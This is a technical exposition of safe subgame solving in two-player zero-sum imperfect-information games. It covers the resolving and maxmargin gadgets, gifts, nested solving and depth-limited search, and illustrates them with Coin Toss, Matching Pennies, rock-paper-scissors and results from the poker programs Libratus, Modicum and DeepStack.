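The proof has two parts. The first shows that, against σ′, entering the subgame is never worth more to Player 1 than her alternative payoff. For each of her information sets *I* at the start of the subgame, let *w*(*I*) be its weight, V(*I*) its alternative payoff and V′(*I*) the most she can earn by entering against σ′. If she chooses well between the two options, her total in the gadget is

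Σ *w*(*I*) · max(V(*I*), V′(*I*))

Player 2 can hold this total to Σ *w*(*I*)V(*I*) by playing the blueprint, since entering against the blueprint is worth at most V(*I*) by definition. He cannot push it lower, because Player 1 can take the alternative payoff every time. An optimal strategy therefore holds her to exactly Σ *w*(*I*)V(*I*), which requires V′(*I*) to be no higher than V(*I*) at every information set with positive weight. Information sets with zero weight make no difference, because they cannot come up while Player 2 follows his earlier strategy.

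The second part works backwards from the subgame to the start of the full game. At Player 1's last decision before the subgame, the value of each action is an average over the information sets that could come next, with weights that depend only on chance and on Player 2's moves outside the subgame. Those moves are the same in σ′ as in σ, so the weights are the same too. The values at the entrance to the subgame are no higher than before, and the values in branches that never lead there have not changed. No action is therefore worth more than before, so the value of the best action has not risen either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier decision, back to the first move. Player 1's best response to σ′ thus earns her no more in the full game than her best response to σ. Because the game value is fixed, Player 2's exploitability cannot have risen.

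The proof does not depend on what Player 1 did before the subgame, so it holds even if the opponent never followed the blueprint. It also covers re-solving in several separate subgames, which matters because a program that re-solves whichever subgame comes up has in effect changed its strategy in all of them. The backward argument still works because no entrance to any of these subgames has become more valuable to the opponent.

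*Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games* (Šustr, Schmid and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that shows why a common blueprint is important here. Player 1 secretly picks heads or tails, and then a public chance event puts Player 2 in one of two situations. Player 2 also picks heads or tails, and Player 1 wins if the picks match. Any strategy in which Player 2 picks heads half the time on average across the two situations is an equilibrium strategy, so he could always pick heads in one and always pick tails in the other. Now suppose a program playing as Player 2 picks heads in whichever situation it meets first and tails in the other. Each choice belongs to some equilibrium, but the program always picks heads in its first game, so an opponent who knows this can pick heads and be certain to win that game. Re-solving from a fixed blueprint avoids this because the alternative payoffs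 in both situations come from the same strategy.

### What the proof assumes

The theorem applies to two-player zero-sum games. Limiting Player 1's winnings protects Player 2 only because whatever Player 1 gains, Player 2 loses. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (Li and Huang, 2026) points out that this is no longer true with three or more players.

Both players must have perfect recall, meaning they never forget what they have seen or done. All the positions in one of Player 1's information sets then share the same history of her own moves. Her earlier choices cannot change the relative likelihood of those positions, so the gadget's weights can omit those choices. Perfect recall also allows the proof to work backwards through her decisions one at a time.

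The subgame must be closed under both players' information, as in the first step of the construction. Suppose Player 2 re-solved only the position in which the coin landed heads. He would guess heads, but he cannot tell this position from the one with tails, so he would have to guess heads there too. This would change play outside the subgame, which the second part of the proof rules out. A subgame that contains every position in a public state always meets this condition.

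The alternative payoffs must be correct. If they are too high by some amount, exploitability can rise by up to that amount. Payoffs that are too low can do more damage, because the blueprint may no longer satisfy them. If Player 2 set both payoffs to −1 in Coin Toss, Player 1 would never do worse by entering, and the gadget game would reduce to guessing a fair coin flip. Every mix of heads and tails would then be a solution, including always guessing heads, which has an exploitability of 0.75.

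In large games, programs often have to estimate these payoffs. In *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) use a neural network's estimate of the value when both players follow the blueprint. They note that the theorem calls for the best-response value, but that earlier researchers got better results with the less conservative estimate.

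Finally, the proof assumes an exact solution. Burch and colleagues bound the damage when both the payoffs and the solution are approximate. Suppose the stored payoffs fall short of the true best-response values by at most ε, and the solution is exploitable by δ within the gadget. Exploitability in the full game then rises by at most

(*n* − 1)ε + δ

where *n* is the number of the opponent's information sets at the start of the subgame. On the last betting round of Texas hold'em, the five shared cards leave 1,081 possible hands, so the bound multiplies any error in the payoffs by 1,080. This is a worst case, but it shows why small errors in the stored values can matter.

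If the payoffs are exact, only δ remains, and more computation can make it as small as needed. In the Leduc experiment where unsafe solving levelled off at 0.08, the exploitability that the gadget added kept falling in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of CFR iterations. The longest run took 25 seconds for 6.4 million iterations, and each iteration required only about 0.1% more computation than with unsafe solving.

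### Safety without improvement

The theorem guarantees only that the new strategy is no worse than the blueprint. The blueprint holds Player 1 to exactly her alternative payoffs, so it is always a solution to the gadget. In Coin Toss, a solver could return Player 2's original strategy unchanged, and he would still forfeit a quarter of the time.

This was good enough for the gadget's original purpose of saving memory. A program could store only the opponent's values at the start of each subgame and rebuild the strategy when needed. Burch and colleagues calculated that a solving method built on this idea could handle limit hold'em in under 16 gigabytes, compared with more than 200 terabytes to store a complete strategy. However, the method would have taken too long to run.

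The solutions for Coin Toss are all equally good within the gadget, but their exploitability ranges from 0.25 to 0.50, depending on which one the solver returns. Kubíček and colleagues note that gadget games typically have infinitely many equilibria, which can perform very differently in the full game. They also prove that re-solving lowers exploitability by at least the total reduction in the opponent's values at the start of the subgame, with each reduction weighted by how often her best response to the new strategy gets there. Moving from the blueprint to an even mix of guesses lowers the value of playing a tails coin by $0.50. Player 1's best response plays every tails coin, and half of all coins are tails, so exploitability falls by 0.25. Moving instead to guessing heads three quarters of the time lowers only the value of playing a heads coin. She sells heads coins anyway, so exploitability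 stays at 0.50.

The gadget cannot improve some blueprints. Kubíček and colleagues return to sequential rock-paper-scissors and give the second player a blueprint of always playing rock. An opponent who chose scissors would always lose, so her alternative payoff for scissors is −1. Only playing rock every time keeps her payoff for scissors that low. The gadget's only solution is therefore the blueprint itself, which is as exploitable as any strategy in the game can be.

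In practice, solvers usually find some improvement. In flop hold'em, Brown and Sandholm's version of the gadget lowered exploitability from 284 to 180 thousandths of a big blind per hand with the 200-bucket blueprint. With the 30,000-bucket blueprint, the gadget lowered exploitability from 41 to 23, whereas unsafe solving had raised it almost tenfold.

Burch and colleagues found a similar pattern in Leduc hold'em with a blueprint that did not distinguish between some of the cards. The blueprint was exploitable for 0.38 chips per hand. The gadget reduced this to between 0.23 and 0.29, while with unsafe solving it was 0.39. But unsafe solving did slightly better, by about 0.004 chips per hand, in direct play against the original blueprint, where its assumption about the opponent's earlier play was correct.

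The gadget can also exclude the best strategy available. In Coin Toss, Player 2's equilibrium guessing strategy lets Player 1 earn $0.50 by playing when the coin lands heads. This is more than her alternative payoff of 0, so the equilibrium strategy does not solve the gadget. Allowing her the $0.50 would do no harm, because she could get the same amount by selling. But the sale lies outside the subgame, and the alternative payoffs reflect only the value of playing on against the blueprint. Later methods use what the opponent gave up elsewhere, which Brown and Sandholm call gifts, or require the new strategy to beat the alternative payoffs by as wide a margin as possible.

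## Getting improvement as well as safety from a subgame

The resolving gadget accepts any strategy that keeps the opponent at or below her alternative payoffs. The blueprint always does this, so the gadget may return a strategy that is no better. In *Refining Subgames in Large Imperfect Information Games*, Moravcik, Schmid and colleagues (2016) proposed finding the strategy that pushes her furthest below those payoffs.

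### Maximising the smallest margin

The margin at one of the opponent's information sets *I* is the amount by which the new strategy lowers what she can earn there:

M(*I*) = V(*I*) − V′(*I*)

As before, V(*I*) is her alternative payoff and V′(*I*) is the most she can earn by entering the subgame against the new strategy. Resolving only requires every margin to be zero or more. Maxmargin solving picks the strategy that maximizes the smallest margin.

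In Coin Toss, Player 1's alternative payoffs are 0 with heads and 1/2 with tails. If Player 2 guesses heads with probability *h* and tails with probability *t*, the margins are 2*h* − 1 for heads and 2*t* − 1/2 for tails. Once he stops forfeiting, he can raise one margin only by lowering the other, so the smaller margin is largest when the two are equal. Both are 1/4 when *h* = 5/8 and *t* = 3/8. Player 1 then earns −$0.25 on average by playing heads and $0.25 by playing tails. Her best response is to sell heads for $0.50 and play tails, which earns her $0.375 on average, compared with the $0.50 she could average against the blueprint.

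CFR cannot maximise a minimum directly, so maxmargin solving uses a different gadget. The program subtracts the alternative payoff from every result in the subgame, then lets the opponent choose which information set to start from. She does best by starting where the margin is smallest, so Player 2 has to raise that margin first.

Every maxmargin solution also solves the resolving gadget, so it is safe. It also guarantees that if the opponent's best response enters the subgame through a given information set, exploitability falls by at least the margin there multiplied by the probability that chance and the re-solving player would bring her to that set. In Coin Toss, this bound is half the margin for tails, or 1/8, which is exactly the fall in exploitability from $0.50 to $0.375.

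An even mix of guesses would have done better still. Maxmargin rules out that mix because the mix leaves the margin for heads at zero, even though Player 2 gains nothing from a positive margin on coins that Player 1 would sell anyway.

### Gifts

Against the blueprint, Player 1 earns nothing on average by playing a heads coin and $0.50 by selling it, so playing it is a mistake that makes a gift of $0.50 to Player 2. Sandholm explains in *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning* that Libratus could give back whatever the opponent had lost through mistakes earlier in the hand and still be as safe as its blueprint. This lets the program defend less against hands the opponent should not have played and more against hands she should have.

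Reach subgame solving, which Brown and Sandholm introduced, adds the gifts to the alternative payoffs. The new payoff at an information set *I* is

V(*I*) + Σ [ V(*I*′) − V(*I*′, *a*′) ]

The sum runs over the opponent's earlier decisions *I*′ on the way to *I*. At each one, V(*I*′) is the value of her best action against the blueprint and V(*I*′, *a*′) is the value of the action she took. The program can then apply either resolving or maxmargin to the new payoffs.

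Suppose that selling the coin ends the game. Player 1's alternative payoff for heads rises from 0 to 1/2, and the payoff for tails stays at 1/2 because playing was already her best action. Resolving now requires only that Player 2 guess heads and tails each at least a quarter of the time. This allows his equilibrium strategy, heads 1/4 and tails 3/4, which the original payoffs excluded. Reach-maxmargin solving chooses the middle of the permitted range, an even mix. This lowers exploitability to 0.25, compared with 0.375 for plain maxmargin. Solving again with the even mix as the new blueprint would lower it to 0.125.

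A gift can disappear when the program re-solves another subgame. If selling leads to another subgame, the program would re-solve that one too, which might cut the value of selling a heads coin from $0.50 to $0.25. Allowing Player 1 to earn $0.50 by playing heads would still be safe, since she could already get that much against the blueprint, but it would cancel the improvement in the other subgame. Brown and Sandholm therefore compare her action only with actions that end the game immediately, whose payoffs cannot change. This gives a lower bound on each gift and preserves the guarantee of improvement.

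The program must also share each gift among all the subgames that could follow. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a version of Coin Toss in which, after Player 1 plays, a public chance event leads to one of two identical guessing subgames with equal probability. The blueprint guesses heads and tails equally often in both, so with a heads coin Player 1 earns $0 on average by playing and $0.50 by selling. If Player 2 re-solves only the first subgame, he can guess tails every time there. Player 1 then earns $1 with heads in the first subgame and $0 in the second, an average of $0.50, the same as selling.

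If he uses the whole gift in both subgames, she earns $1 by playing heads, so playing is no longer a mistake. How much this hurts him depends on the other payoffs. If a tails coin sold for nothing instead of costing $0.50, guessing tails every time in both subgames would raise her best-response value from $0.25 to $0.50. The program must therefore limit the increases it allows so that, when each is multiplied by the probability of reaching that subgame, their sum is no more than the original gift. In this example, the program can let her earn up to $0.50 with heads in each subgame.

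### Estimating the values of good play

Alternative payoffs computed from the blueprint measure how well the opponent does against a flawed strategy. A program could find a better strategy if it knew how well she would do against a good one. In Coin Toss, Player 2's equilibrium guesses let Player 1 earn $0.50 by playing heads and −$0.50 by playing tails. With these as the alternative payoffs, Player 2 has to guess heads at least a quarter of the time and tails at least three quarters of the time. Only the equilibrium strategy does both, so these two payoffs are enough to recover it.

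These numbers are not known in advance, but a blueprint that plays badly may still estimate them well. For example, Brown and Sandholm solved an abstraction of flop hold'em that was 0.02% of the size of the full game. Player 1's strategy was exploitable for 112 thousandths of a big blind per hand and Player 2's for 21. Yet the abstraction put Player 2's expected winnings under perfect play at 35, close to the true figure of about 37. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because it concerns the value of the whole game, while subgame solving needs a value for each of the opponent's information sets.

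Brown and Sandholm estimate those values by working out how much the opponent could win from the blueprint if she kept to the abstraction. They prove that maxmargin solving with estimated payoffs produces a strategy σ′ for which

exp(σ′) ≤ exp(σ\*) + 2Δ

Here σ\* is the least exploitable strategy that Player 2 could obtain by changing the blueprint only inside the subgames. It need not be an equilibrium strategy, because his play before the subgames stays fixed. Δ is the largest error in the estimates. At each of the opponent's information sets at the start of a subgame, the error is the difference between the estimate and the most she could earn there against σ\*.

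The bound contains Δ twice because two errors can add up. First, the opponent may earn up to Δ more against σ\* than the estimates allow, so σ\* can have margins as low as −Δ. Maxmargin solving finds a strategy whose smallest margin is at least −Δ, so the opponent can exceed the estimates by at most Δ. Second, the estimates may themselves be too high by Δ. Unlike in Burch and colleagues' bound for the resolving gadget, the error is not multiplied by the number of information sets, because maxmargin limits the shortfall at each one separately.

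The theorem assumes a game with no private actions, in which both players see every action and only chance events are hidden. Poker qualifies, but rock-paper-scissors with a secret first choice does not. The bound also compares the new strategy with σ\*, not with the blueprint, so if the estimates are poor, re-solving can make the program more exploitable than it was. Brown and Sandholm note that a program could guard against this by also imposing the original resolving conditions.

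Treating estimates as exact limits can also make a solver too rigid. Suppose the estimated values of two of the opponent's information sets are 1 and 10. One strategy holds her to 0.99 and 9.99, while another holds her to 1.01 and 0. The methods described so far would all choose the first, because the second exceeds one of the limits by 0.01. But if the estimates are uncertain, the second is probably much better.

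Distributional alternative payoffs allow for this uncertainty by drawing each payoff at random from a distribution around the estimate. The opponent sees the drawn payoff before deciding whether to enter the subgame, but the solver does not. If the solver's strategy gives the opponent slightly more than the estimate, she becomes only slightly more likely to enter, so the solver can accept this in exchange for a large gain elsewhere. With very narrow distributions the method behaves like resolving, and with very wide ones it maximises the sum of the margins, even if some are negative.

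### Results in hold'em

Brown and Sandholm compared these methods in flop hold'em and in turn hold'em, which adds a third betting round. Both games allow only a few bet sizes. The blueprint distinguished every hand until the last round, where it grouped them into buckets. For each sequence of bets, the last round had about 1.3 million information sets in flop hold'em, grouped into 200, 2,000 or 30,000 buckets, and 55 million in turn hold'em, grouped into 200, 2,000 or 20,000.

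When the shared cards for the last round appeared, the program re-solved the rest of the game without buckets. The researchers then computed the exploitability of the combined strategy in the full, unbucketed game. The table gives some of the results, in thousandths of a big blind per hand. "Small" and "large" refer to two versions of flop hold'em.

| Method | Small flop, 30,000 buckets | Large flop, 200 buckets | Large flop, 30,000 buckets | Turn, 20,000 buckets |
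|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 9.1 | 283.7 | 41.4 | 345.5 |
| Unsafe | 0.55 | 65.6 | 396.8 | 79.3 |
| Resolving | 5.4 | 179.6 | 23.1 | 251.8 |
| Maxmargin | 4.3 | 134.7 | 19.5 | 234.4 |
| Reach-maxmargin, gifts shared | 4.1 | 134.0 | 18.8 | 233.5 |
| Reach-maxmargin, gifts scaled up | 2.6 | 130.3 | 16.4 | 175.5 |
| Resolving with estimated payoffs | 2.4 | 52.6 | 30.1 | 76.4 |
| The same, with distributional payoffs | 3.4 | 49.6 | 10.5 | 74.4 |
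| The same, plus scaled-up gifts | 1.7 | 49.1 | 8.8 | 70.7 |

Reach-maxmargin with shared gifts is the best of the methods with a full guarantee, but it improves only slightly on plain maxmargin. In flop hold'em, re-solving starts just after a chance event with 1,755 possible outcomes, so the program has to divide each gift among a very large number of subgames. Many of these subgames gain nothing from their share, while others would benefit from a larger one.

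In the rows with scaled-up gifts, the researchers multiplied the gifts by the number of outcomes, as if the whole gift were available to each subgame. This weakens the guarantee, but it lowered exploitability in all these games. In a separate test on flop hold'em, multiplying the gifts by about 1,000 worked best, and multiplying by 100,000 gave worse results than using no gifts.

Estimated payoffs made the largest difference when the blueprint was poor. In the large flop game with 200 buckets, they cut exploitability to 52.6, compared with 134.7 for maxmargin. With 30,000 buckets, they did worse than ordinary resolving (30.1 compared with 23.1), but adding distributional payoffs lowered exploitability to 10.5. In the small flop game with 30,000 buckets, distributional payoffs slightly increased exploitability. The best result in the large game, 8.8, is about a fifth of the blueprint's exploitability,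 but it relies on both estimated payoffs and scaled-up gifts, so the strategy is not guaranteed to be at least as hard to exploit as the blueprint.

In the small flop game with 30,000 buckets, unsafe solving left less than a third as much exploitability as the next-best method, but it failed badly in the large game with the same number of buckets. The researchers could tell these cases apart only because the games were small enough to compute exploitability exactly. Full no-limit hold'em is too large for that.

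### Choosing among equally good solutions

Maxmargin beats resolving in every column of the table and has a stronger guarantee. But DeepStack's developers, whose poker program searches during play, found in early experiments that resolving did better than maxmargin. Brown and Sandholm also found that it did far better when they used estimated payoffs.

One reason is that inexact payoffs may make it impossible to keep every margin at or above zero. Maxmargin then concentrates on the worst information set, as though the opponent were certain to be there. Resolving minimises the average shortfall, roughly as though the opponent were equally likely to be in any information set with a negative margin. The program in *Subgame solving without common knowledge* (2021) first tries maxmargin with gifts and switches to resolving with gifts if it cannot make all the margins positive.

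Zhang and Sandholm use a similar rule in Obscuro, a program for a chess variant that hides much of the opponent's position. Obscuro can switch between methods repeatedly while searching for a single move. When it uses resolving, it gives extra weight to information sets that its previous calculation suggested the opponent was likely to reach. It spreads half the weight evenly across the information sets and bases the other half on that calculation, so every set keeps some weight.

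Kubíček and colleagues showed in January 2026 that resolving can beat maxmargin even when the payoffs are exact and the solver searches to the end of the game. They use a version of Matching Pennies in which the opponent secretly chooses heads or tails, and the player then chooses heads, tails or forfeit. The player scores 1 for a match, 0 for a mismatch and -1 for forfeiting. At equilibrium, the player chooses heads and tails equally often and averages 1/2.

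Suppose the blueprint forfeits half the time and chooses heads the other half. Its average payoff is 0 if the opponent chose heads and −1/2 if she chose tails. Any strategy that does at least this well in both cases solves the resolving gadget, including every mix of heads and tails that never forfeits.

| Player's strategy | Average if the opponent chose heads | Average if the opponent chose tails | Exploitability | Solves resolving? | Solves maxmargin? |
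|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint: forfeit 1/2, heads 1/2 | 0 | −0.50 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Always heads | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | Yes | No |
| Heads 3/4, tails 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes | Yes |
| Heads 1/2, tails 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | Yes | No |

Maxmargin raises both averages by the same amount, 0.75, so it keeps the blueprint's bias towards heads. The equilibrium strategy improves more against tails than against heads, so maxmargin excludes it. Resolving allows both the equilibrium strategy and the blueprint.

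These strategies give the same result in the resolving gadget because the opponent can always take her alternative payoff instead of entering the subgame. If she never enters, the player's strategy there does not affect the gadget game's result, so a solver may continue to forfeit. In the full game, she does not have this option and enters the subgame every time.

Kubíček and colleagues deal with this by making the opponent sometimes enter by mistake. She must take each choice the gadget adds with probability at least ε times a chosen prior. The solution, which they call a gadget game sequential equilibrium, is the limit as ε shrinks to zero. The player must therefore respond well even where the opponent would otherwise never enter. In Matching Pennies, equal chances of a mistake after heads and tails rule out forfeiting, so the player's exploitability is at most 0.5 instead of 1. However,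 these mistakes do not determine how the player mixes heads and tails. The solution is still an equilibrium of the gadget game, so it keeps the safety guarantee.

Game theorists have long used similar refinements, but these usually require small mistakes at every decision, which can make the computation numerically unstable. Here, small mistakes are needed only at the added choices. Kubíček and colleagues also prove that for any solution of the gadget game, some refined solution is at least as good against each of the opponent's starting information sets, so searching only refined solutions does not rule out the best result available from the gadget.

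The choice of prior still matters. Kubíček and colleagues recommend setting it from the blueprint, so that it treats the opponent's mistakes as most common in the information sets she would usually reach. Unsafe solving relies on the same information about the opponent, but here the information only affects the choice among strategies that are already safe.

That information may be misleading. In Coin Toss, the blueprint has Player 1 play heads more often than tails, so Player 2, using this prior, guesses heads as often as the safety conditions allow, which is three quarters of the time. He stops forfeiting, but his strategy is still as exploitable as the blueprint.

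Kubíček and colleagues tested the refinement in Leduc hold'em, liar's dice with one four-sided die each, and Goofspiel, a bidding game with five cards per player. For each game they used 25 blueprints from different stages of CFR training and 20 random ones. Adding a prior did not raise exploitability and often lowered it, in some cases by more than half compared with the solution that ordinary CFR found. Without a prior, maxmargin often did better than resolving, but adding one put resolving ahead in Leduc hold'em.

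Resolving with the blueprint as the prior also performed about as well as unsafe solving on poor blueprints, where unsafe solving is strongest. CFR needed more iterations to converge to the refined solutions, but stopping early gave results no worse than resolving without the prior. The games were all small, and the researchers leave Texas hold'em for future work.

A later experiment shows that the gadget's results depend heavily on solving it accurately. In August 2026, Kubicek and colleagues replaced CFR with a neural network that continues training during play. They re-solved every decision in Goofspiel, Leduc hold'em and a tiny version of Battleship, starting from weak, medium and strong blueprints. The resolving gadget improved the weak blueprints more than the other methods did, but slightly raised the exploitability of the strongest ones in Goofspiel and Leduc. The researchers suggest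 that this happened because the training was noisy and because there was too little time to reach equilibrium in the earlier subgames, whose errors then carried over into later ones.

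## Re-solving at every move and stopping before the end of the game

In the flop and turn hold'em experiments, the program re-solved a subgame once, when the last shared cards appeared, and then followed that solution to the end of the hand. A program can gain more by solving again whenever the opponent acts, partly because a blueprint contains only a few bet sizes, while an opponent in no-limit poker can bet almost any amount.

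### Bets outside the abstraction

Suppose a blueprint includes bets of $100 and $200, and the opponent bets $150. The traditional method, action translation, treats the bet as one of the sizes in the blueprint. But according to Brown and Sandholm, the best response to $150 is probably quite different from the best response to either $100 or $200.

For example, an opponent could profit by betting $150 into a $100 pot on the last betting round. If she is bluffing, she wins the pot when the program folds and loses her bet when it calls. To stop bluffs from making money, the program should call a $100 bet half the time, a $150 bet two fifths of the time and a $200 bet a third of the time. If it treats $150 as $200, it calls too rarely, and each bluff earns her an average of (2/3 × 100) − (1/3 × 150), or about $17. If it treats $150 as $100, it calls too often, and each unbeatable hand earns her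 an extra $15 on average.

The leading rule for action translation, pseudo-harmonic mapping, rounds the opponent's bet up or down at random, with probabilities that give the right calling rate in simple cases like this one. But the program still plays the rest of the hand as though the pot were a different size.

Nested subgame solving instead computes a response to the actual bet by solving a subgame that starts just after it. For each hand the opponent might hold, the program sets her alternative payoff to the value of her best action within the blueprint's abstraction. It then looks for a strategy that leaves her no better off for betting outside the abstraction. The program adds this solution to its blueprint and repeats the process the next time she makes such a bet.

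These alternative payoffs are estimates, so nested solving is not strictly safe. Brown and Sandholm found that the estimates are generally good if the blueprint includes a few near-optimal actions.

They tested nested solving in a version of flop hold'em with bets of 0.5, 0.75 and 1 times the pot. The program's blueprint distinguished every hand but left out the 0.75 bet, which its opponent could use. With pseudo-harmonic mapping, the program was exploitable for 1,465 milli big blinds (thousandths of a big blind) per hand. With nested solving, the figure fell to 119 using reach-maxmargin, 122 using maxmargin and 150 using resolving.

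Unsafe solving did about as well as resolving, at 148, so most of the gain came from responding to the actual bet rather than from the choice of safe method. But unsafe solving needs a larger subgame, because the blueprint gives no probability for a bet it does not contain. The program has to start from the decision before the bet and recompute its response to every action the opponent could have taken. If the opponent's first action of the hand is not in the blueprint, the program has to re-solve the whole game.

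### Libratus

Libratus, which Brown and Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, has three modules. The first computes the blueprint with a form of CFR that samples parts of the game tree and usually skips actions that have done very badly so far. Skipping these actions made it about three times faster. The blueprint uses buckets only in the last two betting rounds.

The second module, nested subgame solving, takes over by the start of the third round, or earlier if the rest of the game is small enough, and solves again after every opponent bet. It uses no buckets, so the blueprint's strategy for the last two rounds serves only to estimate the alternative payoffs. It also varies its own bet sizes from hand to hand, which forces opponents to keep adapting.

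In the first two rounds, Libratus usually follows the blueprint and rounds unfamiliar bets to nearby sizes. The third module, the self-improver, reduces the resulting error. Overnight during a match, it computes responses to the first-round bet sizes that opponents use most and that are furthest from those in the blueprint. Libratus mainly uses its opponents' bets to find gaps in its own strategy, whereas most earlier learning programs tried to exploit an opponent's mistakes, which can make a program exploitable in turn.

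In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four top specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em. The four split $200,000 in prize money according to how well they did. Libratus beat each of them individually and won overall by 147 milli big blinds per hand. Professionals consider 50 a sizable margin.

Matches against Baby Tartanian8, which won the 2016 computer competition, show roughly how much search contributed. Libratus's blueprint alone lost by 8 milli big blinds per hand, with a margin of error of 15. With nested solving, Libratus won by 63, with a margin of error of 28. It still won by 59 when it used only bet sizes in Baby Tartanian8's own abstraction, so unfamiliar bets explain little of the gain.

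Neither result measures exploitability. The human match is the better evidence because four experts had 20 days to look for weaknesses, but they could not see the program's probabilities, which a best-response calculation uses.

### Why one value per position is not enough

Libratus solves every subgame to the end of the hand. This takes too long early on, so it relies on a detailed blueprint for the early rounds, which took millions of processor-core hours to compute. Chess programs avoid this problem by stopping the search after a few moves and estimating the value of each position reached, which is called a leaf evaluation. Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018), in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, show why an ordinary leaf evaluation does not work with hidden information.

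Their example is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the stakes double if either player chooses scissors. Player 1 secretly chooses first, and then Player 2 chooses. At equilibrium, both play rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Each of Player 1's choices is then worth 0 on average.

If Player 1 searches one move ahead and uses these equilibrium values as her leaf evaluations, all three choices are worth 0. Every strategy then looks equally good, including always playing scissors, which loses 2 points a round to an opponent who plays rock.

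The zeros are correct only while Player 2 keeps to his equilibrium strategy. If Player 1 started to favour scissors, Player 2 would do better by playing more rock, even though he cannot see her choice. The value of choosing scissors therefore depends on how often Player 1 chooses it, so even a perfect evaluation of each position would not help. In Go, by contrast, a position has the same value however likely the player was to move there.

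### Letting the opponent choose how the game continues

Brown and colleagues solve this by giving each leaf a value for each of several strategies the opponent might follow for the rest of the game. When the search reaches a leaf, the opponent chooses one of these strategies, and he must make the same choice at all positions he cannot tell apart. The table gives Player 1's average payoff in their example.

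| Player 1's choice | Player 2 plays the equilibrium mix | Player 2 always plays rock | Player 2 always plays paper | Player 2 always plays scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Paper | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

Player 2 picks a column without knowing the row. If he can choose any column, Player 1 can avoid losing on average only by playing rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%, so the search finds the equilibrium. If Player 2 can choose only from the first two columns, always playing paper looks safe for Player 1, although Player 2 could beat it with scissors.

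Brown and colleagues prove that the search recovers an equilibrium strategy if it has the values for every deterministic continuation and the player follows an equilibrium strategy both before the search and after the leaf. If the subgame does not begin at the start of the game, the search also needs the opponent's best-response values there, as in the resolving gadget.

A real program does not have the equilibrium, so it uses its blueprint, and it can store only a few continuations. Even a few can give the opponent many strategies, because he chooses among them separately at each of his information sets. With ten continuations and 100 information sets, he has 10¹⁰⁰ combinations.

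One way to produce continuations is to distort the opponent's blueprint, for example by multiplying every probability of folding by ten and rescaling. Another is to solve the limited game with a single continuation, find a strategy that beats the solution, add it to the list of continuations, and repeat.

The researchers tested this in flop hold'em, where the program faced a bet that was missing from its blueprint and searched only to the end of the first round. With one value per leaf, the program was more exploitable than with pseudo-harmonic mapping. Adding values made it less exploitable, and with 16 per leaf its exploitability was close to what it would have been if the blueprint had included the bet. Solving to the end of the game would have required a subgame about 10,000 times larger.

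They then built Modicum, a program for full no-limit hold'em that runs on a four-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. Its blueprint took 700 core hours to compute, compared with about 2 million for Baby Tartanian8's strategy. The table shows Modicum's winnings in milli big blinds per hand, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
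| Blueprint without search | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Search with one value per leaf | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Search with several values per leaf | 6 ± 5 | 11 ± 9 |

Search with one value per leaf eliminated most of the deficit against Baby Tartanian8, even though it has no theoretical justification. Both opponents played fixed strategies from a table, so neither could adapt to exploit it.

This approach needs a blueprint that is already reasonably good, and it protects only against the continuations on the list. Pluribus, a program for poker with more than two players, uses a version of it. *Look-ahead Search on Top of Policy Networks in Imperfect Information Games* (2023) combines it with neural networks that supply the strategies.

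### Values that depend on beliefs: DeepStack

The other remedy keeps one evaluation but gives it more information. In poker, a player's range is the probability of each hand she could hold, given her strategy and what has happened so far. A public belief state is the public state plus both players' ranges. Unlike a single position in poker, a public belief state has a definite value when both players play well from there.

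In the rock-paper-scissors example, if Player 1 plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*, the value to her is

V(*r*, *p*, *s*) = min(*p* − 2*s*, 2*s* − *r*, 2*r* − 2*p*)

The three terms are her average payoffs when Player 2 replies with rock, paper and scissors. The value is now −2 for always playing scissors, −1/3 for an even mix, and 0, the highest possible, for the equilibrium mix. A search that uses this function can therefore find the equilibrium. According to *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (2019), belief-based values and lists of continuations are two versions of the same general method.

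Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) used belief-based values in DeepStack, a poker program that has no blueprint for the whole game. Before each of its actions, DeepStack solves a new subgame, plays one action and discards the rest of the solution, a method called continual re-solving. Between decisions, it keeps only its own range and a limit on what the opponent may earn with each hand. These limits act as the alternative payoffs in a resolving gadget. DeepStack updates the range and the limits as follows:

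1. **After its own action,** it replaces the limits with the opponent's values in the solution it has just computed, and uses Bayes' rule to update its own range.
2. **After new shared cards appear,** it takes the limits for those cards from the same solution and removes hands that are no longer possible from its range.
3. **After the opponent acts,** it changes nothing.

The last rule works because each limit already allows for the opponent's best action. If DeepStack holds her to that limit whatever she does, she gains nothing from an unusual bet. So DeepStack never has to translate her bet into a familiar one or know how she chose it.

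At the start of the game, looking four actions ahead reduces the problem from 10¹⁶⁰ decision points to at most 10¹⁷. DeepStack also considers only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and betting everything. This leaves about 10 million decision points, which it can solve in under five seconds on one graphics card.

A neural network supplies the values where the search stops. It takes the pot size, the shared cards and both players' ranges, and returns a value for every hand each player could hold. CFR changes both players' strategies on every iteration, which changes the ranges at the leaves, so the program has to query the network again each time.

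The researchers solved 10 million random situations with four shared cards to the end of the hand, then trained one network on the results. This took more than 175 core years. They trained a second network on a million situations with three shared cards, using the first network to evaluate the leaves.

They prove that if the network's error is always below ε and each search runs T iterations of CFR, DeepStack's exploitability is less than

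k₁ε + k₂/√T

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. More iterations shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged, so search cannot make up for a bad evaluation. The theorem also requires a limit on the largest error, as in the minimax guarantee for chess, whereas training minimised the average error.

The theorem does not cover the program that played. The researchers acknowledge that the guarantee does not hold when the program considers only a few bet sizes. They also sped up some searches by assuming that the opponent's hand usually came from an estimated range, which makes those searches unsafe if the estimate is wrong.

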